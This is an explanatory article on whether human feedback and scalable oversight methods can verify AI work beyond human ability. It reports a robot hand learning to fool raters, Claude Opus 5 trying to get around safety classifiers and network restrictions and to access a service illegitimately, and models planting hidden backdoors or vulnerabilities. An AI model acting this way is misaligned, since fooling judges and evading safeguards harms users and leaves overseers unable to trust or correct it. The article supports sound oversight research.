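# Can human feedback verify AI work on tasks beyond human ability?

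## How human feedback trains AI, and what changes when the work is too hard to judge

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. A chess program can learn from wins and losses, but no formula can score how helpful an answer is or how fair a summary is. Developers use RLHF for such tasks because people can still say which of two answers is better, and the method turns thousands of these choices into a training signal. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine learning.

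Developers also use human judgments to evaluate finished systems. In both training and evaluation, these judgments help only if raters can tell good work from bad. AI systems now produce proofs, programs and research that many raters could not have produced and some cannot follow, so it is an open question whether a rater's approval still verifies the work.

### From comparisons to a reward

The modern form of the method comes from a collaboration between the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained AI systems, called agents, to control simulated robots and play Atari video games without access to the game score or any other built-in measure of success. Each agent began by acting at random. People watched pairs of video clips of its behavior, each one to two seconds long, and picked the clip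 they preferred. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict those choices by giving every clip a score. The agent then learned by trial and error to behave in ways that earned high scores from the reward model, a process known as reinforcement learning. People compared clips of the new behavior, and the cycle repeated.

The link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that works much like chess ratings. If the reward model gives clips A and B the total scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

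$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Equal scores give each option a 50 percent chance of being picked. A lead of 1 raises that chance to 73 percent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the recorded picks as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for human error by assuming that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time.

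The reward model reduces the amount of human feedback the method needs. Raters spent three to five seconds on each comparison and between half an hour and five hours on each task, and they saw less than 1 percent of what the agent did. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an announcement of the same work, describes a simulated robot that learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons. A person made those comparisons in less than an hour, while the robot practiced for about 70 simulated hours.

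Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can recognize the right behavior but can't demonstrate it. For example, raters could train a robot to do a backflip if they knew what a backflip looks like, even if they didn't know how to move the robot's joints. So from the start, RLHF was a tool for tasks that raters can't perform themselves, but it has always required them to recognize when the task is done right.

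*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to language models that follow general written instructions. OpenAI hired 40 contractors using a screening test. The contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the language model GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Next they ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model on another 31,000 prompts using the reward model's scores, with no human labels. The contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had less than a hundredth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

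The reward model's only information about what is good comes from people's rankings, and the language model has little besides the examples and the reward model's scores. The final evaluation also relied on human judgment. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT mainly by having their labelers rate its outputs on new prompts. Labelers who had produced no training data liked the outputs about as much, which rules out a model that has merely learned the quirks of 40 people, but this check cannot expose a mistake that most people make.

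Such shared mistakes are worse for RLHF than careless ones. Random slips cancel out over many comparisons, and the 10 percent allowance accounts for them. But if, on some class of question, 70 raters in 100 pick a fluent wrong answer over a clumsy right one, the best fit under the formula above gives the wrong answer a score about 0.85 higher. Adding ten thousand similar raters would only make that estimate more precise. Christiano and colleagues let raters say they couldn't compare two clips, and dropped those pairs from the data. This helps only when raters realize the task is too hard, so it doesn't catch confident mistakes.

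### When an AI system does the rating

People are slow and expensive, so developers have handed part of the rating to AI. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same procedure with an AI as the rater. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method at the AI company Anthropic to train a model to avoid harmful answers. The team wrote roughly ten principles in plain English. A model answered provocative prompts, criticized its answers using a principle and rewrote them, and the team trained it on the rewritten versions. In the reinforcement stage that followed, the improved model produced two answers to each prompt, and an AI rater chose the one that better fitted a principle. The team trained a reward model on these choices and on human choices about helpfulness.

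*Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a 2026 paper on what raters' judgments stand for, calls RLAIF a major new trend. It reports that early studies found RLAIF much cheaper than RLHF and about as good or better on benchmarks.

This design still relies on human judgment, but at different points. Anthropic's researchers chose the principles, in what Bai and colleagues describe as a fairly ad hoc way. They also decided the right answers to the 438 comparisons used to test whether a model could act as a rater. On that test, models that reasoned step by step before choosing did almost as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Crowd workers then judged the finished system. These human checks work for rudeness or dangerous advice, which people can recognize. For work that people can't rate, RLAIF leaves open how anyone would know whether the AI rater is right. Bai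 and colleagues wrote that an AI supervisor of very capable systems must keep pace with their capabilities and stay aligned with human intentions. They also warned that automating supervision may obscure how decisions are made.

### Reward hacking

Training an AI on any imperfect measure of success can lead to reward hacking, in which the AI finds an easy solution that formally maximizes its objective but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described the problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as their running example. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can shut its eyes. If it is rewarded for how much bleach it uses, because bleach use normally goes along with cleaning, it can pour the bleach down the drain.

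The reward signal in RLHF can fail in two ways. First, the reward model may mispredict what people would prefer, and the system in training may find outputs that score well but that no person would like. New comparisons correct this because people see the odd outputs and mark them down. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback throughout training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Second, people may misjudge the outputs. OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp an object but learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the trick. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth. Most remedies for harder tasks also try to make the work easier for people to judge.

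### Three senses of "beyond human ability"

No such lines exist for a long proof or a research result, and the reasons differ from case to case.

Some work is too long to read in the time available. By September 2026, Anthropic had announced, in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Its model Claude wrote the proof largely on its own over 11 days. The proof is written in the language of Lean, a program that automatically checks every step. Without Lean, a mathematician would have to read 11 days of machine output, which is possible in principle, given enough time.

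Other work is outside the rater's expertise. Anthropic still pays crowd workers to choose between outputs, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July. The company tests the same model on law, healthcare and organic chemistry. A rater with no chemistry who compares two answers about a reaction can judge them by little except how sure each one sounds, and Anthropic was surprised at how often Opus 5's answers sounded certain when its confidence was low. A chemist could do better, so the difficulty here is finding one and paying for their time.

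Some work is beyond any living expert's ability to judge conclusively. One example is research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude, working autonomously, trained models to do better on public benchmarks for ten categories of alignment failure. It found a fix for all ten without degrading the models' capabilities. Anyone can read the benchmark scores, but nobody has an answer key for checking whether the repaired models would behave well in situations the benchmarks leave out. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024), one of the leaders of the InstructGPT team, picked out alignment research as the task that most needs good supervision. He said that it often has no ground truth, meaning no known correct answer to score against.

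The boundaries move over time. A better tool can make an unreadable proof checkable, and a problem no expert can solve this year may later have a textbook solution. But more money and time help only when the work is too long to check or the reviewers lack expertise that someone else has, not when no expert exists.

### Good work and safe work

A judge may check AI work for quality, such as whether an answer is right or a program runs, and for safety, meaning whether the work hides something harmful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, draws a related distinction between mistakes and misalignment. If an AI system running a power grid overloads a line because it did not know the line needed maintenance, it has made a mistake. A system is misaligned if it gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny even though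 it knows they are wrong. The paper uses "know" broadly, so that a bias instilled by training counts too.

The difference affects how much a check can reveal. Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 inside the company caught occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. The model did this to finish the user's task, so a rater who saw only the finished task might well have approved. These attempts appeared in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs, so someone who read 1,000 outputs picked at random would have less than a one-in-ten chance of seeing one. A sample of that size is useful for estimating average quality but unlikely to reveal rare misconduct. Deliberate concealment would lower the odds further. Leike gives the example of a model that slips subtle security vulnerabilities into code, one after another,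 until it has enough to exploit.

Leike nonetheless argued that solving the quality problem would do much to solve the safety problem. If developers can get a model to use its full ability as a judge, they can use it to monitor other models. A monitor as capable as the system it watches should catch misconduct, provided that detecting misconduct is easier than committing it. He added that a model using all its capability on the task has none left for plotting, though he conceded that such a model might behave well almost always and still misbehave in rare cases. The monitoring argument is the stronger of the two, but it depends entirely on detection being easier, which isn't guaranteed when the model that did the work has chosen where to hide the flaw.

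### Scalable oversight and its remedies

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, and the meaning of the phrase has shifted. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used it for tasks that people could judge correctly but didn't have time to judge often. Their example was a cleaning robot that should throw out candy wrappers but keep stray cellphones. People could tell it which was which, but not every time. The true objective was something like how happy the user would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours. Training had to rely on signals that were quicker to check, such as whether any dirt was visible, and consult the true objective only occasionally.

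Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, dropped that assumption. They defined scalable oversight as the ability to supervise models reliably, through labels, reward signals or critiques, in a way that still works after the models reach broadly human-level performance. The supervisor may then lack knowledge the model has, and the model may be trying to mislead. Shah and colleagues expect oversight to get harder as the capability gap between supervisor and model widens, so they plan to use AI in the oversight.

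Most of the proposed remedies try to make the work easier for people to judge. Decomposition splits a task into smaller tasks that people can check, then combines the answers. Amplification gives a person AI helpers so that the team can judge what the person alone could not. Debate has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's false claims. A critic model looks for flaws in another model's output and reports them to the judge, who then only has to confirm them. Weak-to-strong generalization instead trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels. If this works, the model ends up more accurate than the supervisor.

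All of these are hard to test because, as *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes, people by definition struggle to evaluate performance on the tasks that require scalable oversight. Four kinds of evidence partly get around this problem.

Theoretical work assumes idealized judges and AI systems. A proof can show that a method rewards true answers if, say, the judge never errs on small steps, but it can't show that real judges meet that condition. Experiments use tasks where the researchers know the correct answer and the judge does not. Some check the answer by running a program. Others, in a design called sandwiching, have non-experts supervise a model and experts grade the result. These experiments measure how often judges are right, but only on tasks that somebody can already solve. Leike pointed out that neither kind of experiment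 scales, because at some point nobody is better informed than the judge and able to supply the labels. He favored planting a known flaw in an output and checking whether the judge finds it. This doesn't require knowing how good the original output was, but planted flaws may not resemble natural ones.

Training runs show how well judges do once a system has practiced winning their approval. A judge who does well on ordinary outputs may do badly on outputs selected for approval over thousands of rounds of training, as happened on a small scale with the robot hand. Mathematics, AI development and incident investigation provide examples of difficult work with real consequences. Outside mathematics, though, people often find out late or never whether the work was right, and the record doesn't show flaws that nobody noticed.

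## Why checking an answer can be harder than producing it

Human feedback can verify work beyond human ability only if people can check work they couldn't have done themselves. Some tasks are easy to check. A hard Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute by looking for repeated digits. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that engineers need years to write the code behind a website like Instagram, yet it takes little time to see whether the site works. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook (2024) gives the example of factoring the product of two 1,000-digit prime numbers. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

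In computer science, a yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Does this Sudoku have a solution?" is in NP, for grids of any size, because the filled-in grid is the proof. The class P contains the problems that a computer can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems are quick to check but slow to solve.

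This supports optimism less than it seems to. By definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, so the belief concerns tasks that are easy to check. It isn't evidence about how many of the tasks people give to AI are easy to check. Problems in NP are also guaranteed to have a short proof only when the answer is "yes". If a very large Sudoku has no solution, there may be no short proof of that.

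### What makes checking hard

It is also easier to show that a program has a flaw than to show that it has none. One input that crashes the program proves that it has a bug, but the program can handle a thousand inputs correctly and still fail on the next. A visitor to a website can see that it loads, but can't confirm that it never leaks a password. Leike argued in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that a critic model helps with every bug it reports. However, its reports don't show that it has found them all.

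Sometimes nobody can say what a good answer is. In a discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), alignment researcher John Wentworth gives the example of choosing a refrigerator. He wants the one that is best by his own long-term values, but he can't write a test for that, because neither what he says he wants nor what he buys matches those values exactly. Even a mathematical proof that one refrigerator is best wouldn't help, since he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were right. More computing power doesn't solve this problem, because nobody has stated it in a form a computer could work on.

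*Flood and Harvest* (2026) proves a related result about mathematics. It considers a program that tries to produce the valuable statements among all the valid ones, and can use a perfect checker to test whether any statement is valid. The program can cover the valuable statements broadly only under the same condition that applies without the checker. The checker does help by letting the program replace false statements with trivial ones, but someone still has to decide which theorems are valuable.

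The quality of other work becomes clear only years later. Suppose an AI system proposes a new coating for a steel bridge. A laboratory can measure the coating's hardness in a week, but nobody can be certain that it survives forty winters until forty winters have passed. A rater who compares two coatings today is predicting which will last longer, and RLHF trains the system on that prediction. Waiting doesn't always help, either. Wentworth imagines a product built by 100 workers that fails if any one of them makes a mistake. After it fails, a worker who made one part still doesn't know whether that part caused the failure.

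Someone can also plant a flaw that no practical search will find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a contractor to train a model for approving loans. The contractor adds a hidden backdoor that uses digital signatures, which are codes that prove who sent a message. The altered model checks whether certain small details of each application form a valid signature. It approves the loan if they do, and otherwise behaves exactly like an honestly trained model. Only the contractor has the secret key for making valid signatures and can tell applicants which details to change. A tester who tries out applications without the key can't find any that the two models treat differently, unless the tester can forge signatures.

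An inspector who reads the model's internals might notice the signature check. For some simple types of model, Goldwasser and colleagues removed that clue too, by hiding the backdoor in the random numbers used in training. They proved under cryptographic assumptions that nobody could detect it in a reasonable time, even with the whole model to inspect. The proofs rule out a general guarantee that enough testing will find any hidden flaw. They don't show that today's AI systems plant such flaws, or that a large language model could hide one this well.

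### How a judge's mistakes add up

A judge can be right most of the time and still approve a lot of bad work. Suppose 200 of 1,000 outputs are right, and a judge passes 95 percent of the right ones and 10 percent of the wrong ones. The judge then passes 190 right outputs and 80 wrong ones, so about 30 percent of the passed outputs are wrong.

Now suppose the system trains against this judge and learns, through reward hacking, to make its wrong outputs more convincing. If the judge now passes 60 percent of them, the result changes as follows.

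| | Right outputs passed | Wrong outputs passed | Share of passed outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 190 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 70% |
| After training | 190 of 200 | 480 of 800 | 28% |

In general, if *p* is the share of outputs that are right, *t* the pass rate of right outputs and *f* the pass rate of wrong ones, then

$$\text{share of passed outputs that are right} = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

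The example holds *p* at 20 percent, but training may also make more outputs right. Training would have to raise *p* to 60 percent to keep the final figure at 70 percent despite the weaker judging. The developer might not notice if it fell short, because the number of passed outputs rises from 270 to 670 in the example, which looks like progress to anyone who can't tell which ones are wrong. The 60 percent rate at which the weaker judge passes wrong outputs is invented. Measured rates come from training runs that reward a model for convincing a judge.

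### Why rare failures escape a sample

Random checks are unlikely to catch misconduct as rare as that of Opus 5, even if the judge is perfect. If a system does something dangerous once in 10,000 cases and the judge checks 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000} \approx 0.095$$

or about 10 percent. It would take about 30,000 checks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one failure. Meanwhile, a system that handles a million cases would fail about 100 times.

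Average quality is easier to estimate from a sample because an occasional poor answer hardly changes it. If 80 percent of a system's answers are right, the share of right answers in a random sample of 1,000 will usually be between 77.5 and 82.5 percent. For safety, one failure in 10,000 answers can matter more than the average, for example if an assistant deletes a hospital's records.

Judges can improve their odds of catching a failure by checking the kinds of request where failures are likely, but they need some idea of which kinds those are. If the system fails on one in 100 requests of a certain kind, 1,000 checks of that kind will almost certainly expose a failure.

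### Christiano and Wentworth

Alignment researchers disagree about how much these difficulties matter in practice. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from preferences, is optimistic. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. Christiano understood Yudkowsky to think that humans couldn't verify an AI system's contributions to alignment research, and he called this view probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He wrote that in research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". If that holds for alignment, people can give the research to AI systems and check the results.

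Wentworth thinks that checking is often too hard to rely on. His evidence includes the things in his house. He expects that if he picked one at random, such as his keyboard or carpet, and researched it in depth, he would usually find a flaw that he hadn't noticed and would have paid to fix. Because buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects alignment research by AI systems to go wrong in the same way, since the people who order it don't know what to look for.

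He has also used an example from the theory of computing. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop or run forever.

Christiano replied that the person who delegates the work doesn't have to accept arbitrary programs. They can reject one that is too tangled to follow and ask for one that obviously stops. Wentworth objected that an adversary could write a program that looks obviously fine but isn't. Christiano answered that somebody could then point out the trick, and that he would expect to recognize it. He had looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking malicious code, and found that laypeople could understand the attacks fairly quickly once someone explained them. Wentworth was unconvinced, because people wouldn't normally notice the tricks that they can't recognize. Christiano suggested testing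 this in cases where the truth eventually comes out, such as a claim that a program is vulnerable, which someone can prove by breaking in.

Several readers of Wentworth's 2024 essay argued that he was attacking the wrong claim, because checking something can be easier than producing it and still be hard. They said that a shopper can tell a bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one, and that flaws in a refrigerator matter to the argument only if building a better refrigerator is easier than noticing them. Wentworth answered that if people must rule out strategic deception in dangerous AI systems to survive, and they can't check for it, being able to check every other property won't save them.

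The readers are right about the slogan, but Wentworth's answer is closer to what matters for human feedback. Raters need to make few enough mistakes for the purpose, whether or not checking is easier than doing. A task can be slightly easier to check than to do and still be far too hard for them to check. Wentworth's examples of household goods are weak evidence, though, because he admits that the claim takes a lot of effort to test, and people do buy products that work, such as bottles that hold water. Christiano's claim that people will recognize a flaw when someone shows it to them is the most useful point in the exchange, because debate and AI critics depend on it and experiments can test it.

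### Oversight on a budget

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that discussions of oversight focus too much on actions that humans could never understand. He expects that the more common problem with the first very powerful systems will be the number of actions they take. People could understand any one action given enough time, but there would be far too many to study each one that closely.

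A typical action might be a change to a company's code. The reviewer has to understand the relevant code, what the change was for and which tests the AI system ran, then decide whether the change is good and whether it adds a vulnerability. At ten minutes each, a million such reviews would take about 80 years of full-time work. A subtle vulnerability might take a week to find, and the developer could spend that long on only a few of the changes.

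On this view, a good oversight method gives a better judgment for the same amount of human time. Shlegeris suggests that if larger models learn from fewer examples, developers might do best to buy far fewer ratings and spend much more on each. He also distinguishes having too few ratings from getting them too late, since a slow review can delay an AI system that needs permission to act.

Shlegeris's argument covers work that is too long to check and work that needs scarce expertise, but not a backdoor that would take longer than the age of the universe to find. He accepts that for sufficiently subtle actions, there is no practical difference between a check that would take too many resources and one that is impossible. But he thinks the first dangerous systems won't be that far ahead of people.

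### Measuring the gap in language models

Researchers can have the same language model answer questions and check answers, then compare how well it does each. They call the difference the generation-verification gap. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines a model as having a gap if choosing one answer from several attempts gives the right answer more often than a single attempt does. This definition is easy to meet, because an improvement from 20 percent to 25 percent correct is enough, and the choice can be a simple majority vote among the model's own attempts.

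Tests of factual knowledge show a gap between producing an answer and checking it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 for the final scores of professional basketball games from around 2013. The model gave the right score half the time. Shown a score and asked whether it was correct, it accepted 80 percent of the right ones and rejected 88 percent of the wrong ones. Guessing would get half of these yes-or-no questions right, so the advantage is smaller than it looks. In further tests, smaller models learned to recognize an invented fact before they could recall it. But after training replaced an old answer with a new one, the models gave the new answer and still accepted the old one.

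Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of questions. They measured how much accuracy rises if a model keeps answering until a checker accepts. In the long run, this gain equals the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. For the invented judge above, the gain is 50 points before training and 8 points after. Checking helped more in logic and mathematics than on questions about facts or specialist knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing one.

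The two results on facts may differ because the wrong answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues altered true statements, while Lu and colleagues used mistakes that models had actually made. A checker may share the misunderstanding behind a real mistake, and Lu and colleagues found direct signs of this. Checkers accepted more wrong answers the more their own answers resembled those of the model they were checking, and models gained least from checking themselves.

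More capable models also make mistakes that are harder to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another. One checker, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, rejected 68 percent of the wrong mathematics answers from a weak model but only 17 percent of those from a strong one. Nobody had trained the strong model to fool this checker. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong models made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

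Hard problems caused a different error, in which checkers rejected right answers. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared the results. On the hard problems, 39 percent of the wrongful rejections involved a mistake in the checker's own solution. The models in both 2025 studies are well behind those of late 2026, so the exact percentages are out of date. But the pattern is a bad sign for human raters, who will increasingly be checking systems more capable than themselves.

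### Whether the checker must be stronger

A more capable checker usually does better, but not always. Zhou and colleagues found that on the hardest problems, and on answers from strong models, GPT-4o and a far smaller checker were both of little use, and GPT-4o added little more than the smaller one.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested whether a checker needs to be stronger than the model it checks. They had a second model read the first model's answer and measured how improbable the words were according to the second model. A high value suggests that the second model would have answered differently, which may mean that the answer is wrong. They scored the method by how often a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher value than a randomly chosen right one, so chance gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

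On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the method scored 0.73 on average, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. Checkers of the same size as the first model but from a different family did as well as much stronger ones. Gorbett and Jana think this is because models with different training make different mistakes. On the open-ended trivia questions of TriviaQA, stronger checkers helped, because a checker can't detect a wrong answer if it has the same gap in its knowledge as the first model. Pairs with a large difference in accuracy scored 0.78, compared with 0.59 for pairs with a small difference.

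These results qualify the idea that a supervisor must be more capable than the system it supervises, but they don't show that a weaker supervisor is enough. Models of the same size weren't always equally accurate. In one of the best-scoring pairs on MMLU, the checker got 72 percent of the questions right and the other model got 56 percent. Gorbett and Jana didn't test any pair in which the checker was less accurate, as a person would be when judging work beyond human ability. In one trivia pair, where the checker was only one percentage point more accurate, the method did worse than chance.

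A simpler method worked much better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The second model solved each problem itself, and the researchers compared the two answers. Disagreement between them scored 0.90, against 0.62 for measuring improbable words. But this method requires doing the task again, so it doesn't help a judge who can't do the task.

Another option is to use several weak checkers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) warns against averaging their scores equally, because the worst checkers can drag down the result. Giving the reliable ones more weight can help, if someone can identify them. However, *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) points out that a whole family of checkers can miss the same kind of error. Adding more checkers from that family doesn't help. Even models from different companies may have this problem.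 Davidson and colleagues found that when GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered questions about past stock-market prices, both were right more than 90 percent of the time, but they were wrong together more than twice as often as chance would predict.

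## Splitting a task into parts that people can check

When a piece of work is too big for one person to judge, people can try splitting it into parts, which is called decomposition. Suppose a city has a 300-page report that recommends a tram line instead of more buses. Nobody at city hall has the time or expertise to check all of it, but one person can check whether a table adds up, or whether a cited study supports the sentence that cites it. Factored cognition is the broader idea that people or models can do hard thinking in small, separate pieces.

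Two proposals from 2018 turned the idea into methods for training AI in which models do most of the small pieces. A simpler method uses one model and one judge, and has the judge grade every step of the model's reasoning.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a method called iterated amplification. A person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of the current model. The person asks a subquestion, a copy answers it, and the person uses that answer to choose the next subquestion. After a few of these, the person answers the original question. The model then trains to give the same answer that the whole team gave, and the cycle repeats with better copies. If *H* is the person and *X*ₙ is the model after *n* rounds, then

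$$X_{n+1}\ \text{learns to imitate}\ \mathrm{Amplify}^{H}(X_n)$$

where Amplify stands for *H* working with copies of *X*ₙ.

At first the model answers at random, so the person can only answer questions that need no help, such as whether one table in the tram report adds up. The model learns to answer those. The person can then ask the copies for several such answers and use them to judge whether the construction estimate fits the cost of similar projects. Once the model can do that too, the team can take on the whole budget, and then the whole report. If every question splits into four at each of these three steps, the verdict on the report depends on the answers to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 of the smallest questions, and nobody has read all 300 pages.

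The finished model answers the question directly, without working through this tree, and may reach its answer in a quite different way. Training takes far more answers than a person could give, so a second model learns to imitate how the person picks subquestions and combines the answers, and it takes the person's place most of the time. The person's values affect the answers through those choices, for example in how they weigh a shorter journey against disruption during construction.

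### Recursive reward modeling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed recursive reward modeling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. People first use ordinary RLHF to train models on tasks whose results they can judge unaided. Those models then help people rate the outputs of a model that does a harder task, and that model can later help people rate work that is harder still.

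Suppose the city now wants a model that writes transport reports. A person can't reliably say which of two 300-page drafts is better. But people can train one helper to summarize a chapter, another to compare cited figures with their sources, and another to list groups of residents whom a draft overlooks, because each output is short enough to judge. The person then uses the helpers' findings to pick the better draft, and the report-writing model learns from these picks through RLHF. Once trained, that model might help people judge a 20-year plan for the whole region.

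In iterated amplification, the team has to produce the answer that the model copies. Recursive reward modeling only requires the team to rate the model's work, so the model can write a report that nobody on the team could have written. But because the model trains against the team's judgment, it can learn to exploit gaps in that judgment. Leike and colleagues therefore warned that the split of the evaluation must be exhaustive. If no helper checks what the report says about noise, the model gains nothing by getting noise right and may sacrifice accuracy there to score better elsewhere. They suggested having one model propose how to split the evaluation and another point out what the split leaves out.

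Debate uses the same tree of subquestions, but two opposing models search it, so the judge has to examine only the branch they disagree about.

### Grading each step

A judge can also split up a model's reasoning and mark every step (process supervision) instead of only the final answer (outcome supervision). A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, so a judge who marks only answers would reward an invalid method. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step? (2025)* gives this kind of case as one reason to grade steps. The other is that step grades show where a solution went wrong.

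*Let's Verify Step by Step (2023)* compared grading each step of a solution with grading only its outcome, using mathematics problems. The researchers trained several reward models on the same solutions and varied only the grading, which a large model did in place of humans. Each reward model then picked one solution from 500 attempts at a problem. Reward models trained on step grades picked better than those trained on outcome grades, whatever the amount of training data.

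The size of step grading's advantage depends on the comparison. Checking final answers against a key did worst, partly because it accepts bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. Outcome supervision did noticeably better when the large model graded whole solutions instead, though still not as well as step grading. The researchers thought this second comparison was more relevant but left readers to decide.

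As a training signal, step grades are harder to collect than outcome grades and easier to exploit if the grading is slightly wrong, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)*. A learned model usually assigns them, and *VeriGate (2026)* points out that such a model can be biased or badly calibrated, while a trustworthy check of the final answer is hard to fool. The tram report has no answer key, though, so a judge may only be able to grade its steps.

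### How errors accumulate

All of these methods assume that the task splits into parts and that a judge can assess each part without seeing the rest. They also assume that mistakes on the parts don't pile up. Suppose a judge gets each of the 64 smallest questions about the tram report right 99 percent of the time, and the mistakes are independent. The chance that all 64 answers are right is

$$0.99^{64} \approx 0.53$$

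or little better than a coin toss. The tree also contains 21 points at which someone combines four answers into one. If those go right 99 percent of the time too, the chance of a tree with no mistakes falls to 43 percent. For a 95 percent chance of getting just the 64 small questions right, the judge would have to be right 99.92 percent of the time on each.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because many mistakes don't matter. A wrong total in a minor table, for example, won't change the verdict on the tram. It is too optimistic in another, because the judge's accuracy may fall below 99 percent once a system trains against it.

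Leike and colleagues left open whether errors would accumulate or training could correct them. They mentioned using several models instead of one as one remedy. The same idea works with people. If three judges assess each part and the majority decides, the verdict on a part is wrong only when at least two judges are mistaken.

| Who judges each part | Chance that a given part is wrong | Chance that all 64 are right |
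|---|---|---|
| One judge, right 99% of the time | 1% | 53% |
| Majority of three, with independent mistakes | 0.03% | 98% |
| Majority of three, with half of each judge's mistakes common to all three | 0.51% | 72% |

Redundancy works very well in the middle row, but it takes three times the work. In the last row, even a thousand judges per part couldn't raise the final figure above 73 percent, because the shared mistakes remain.

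Another form of redundancy is to work out the same answer in different ways. One task that Christiano and colleagues used in 2018 was to find the shortest path through a network. Their procedure generated two candidates for the first step, rejected any that wasn't connected to the starting point, and kept the one that seemed closer to the destination. If the helpers' answers contradicted each other, the procedure could return a question mark instead of a guess. City officials could likewise compare two separate estimates of how many people would ride the tram. Such comparisons catch a mistake only if the mistake makes the answers differ.

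### Whether the helpers stay honest

Iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling also need each generation of helpers to be honest, because people use those helpers to train the next one. Leike and colleagues compared the reasoning to a proof by induction. If the first model is aligned, and people with aligned helpers always produce another aligned model, then every model in the series is aligned. If one helper is dishonest, the argument fails for every later model, and the people training those models are the least able to notice, since they do less and less of the checking themselves.

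Imitating honest answers doesn't guarantee an honest model, because a model that told the truth only when the team could check would match the team's answers in training just as well as one that always told the truth. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI (2020)* describes a version of amplification that tries to deal with this by having the person, with the model's help, inspect the model whenever training changes it. The survey *AI Alignment (2023)* similarly argues that accurate feedback is not enough for recursive reward modeling, and that people also need tools for seeing inside the models to prevent deception.

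### Early tests

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five puzzles with known answers. One was to find where an item ends up after someone repeats the same shuffle of 64 items up to 63 times. This puzzle can be split into smaller steps. For example, finding an item's position after 40 shuffles can be split into finding its position after 20, then finding where an item in that position goes after 20 more.

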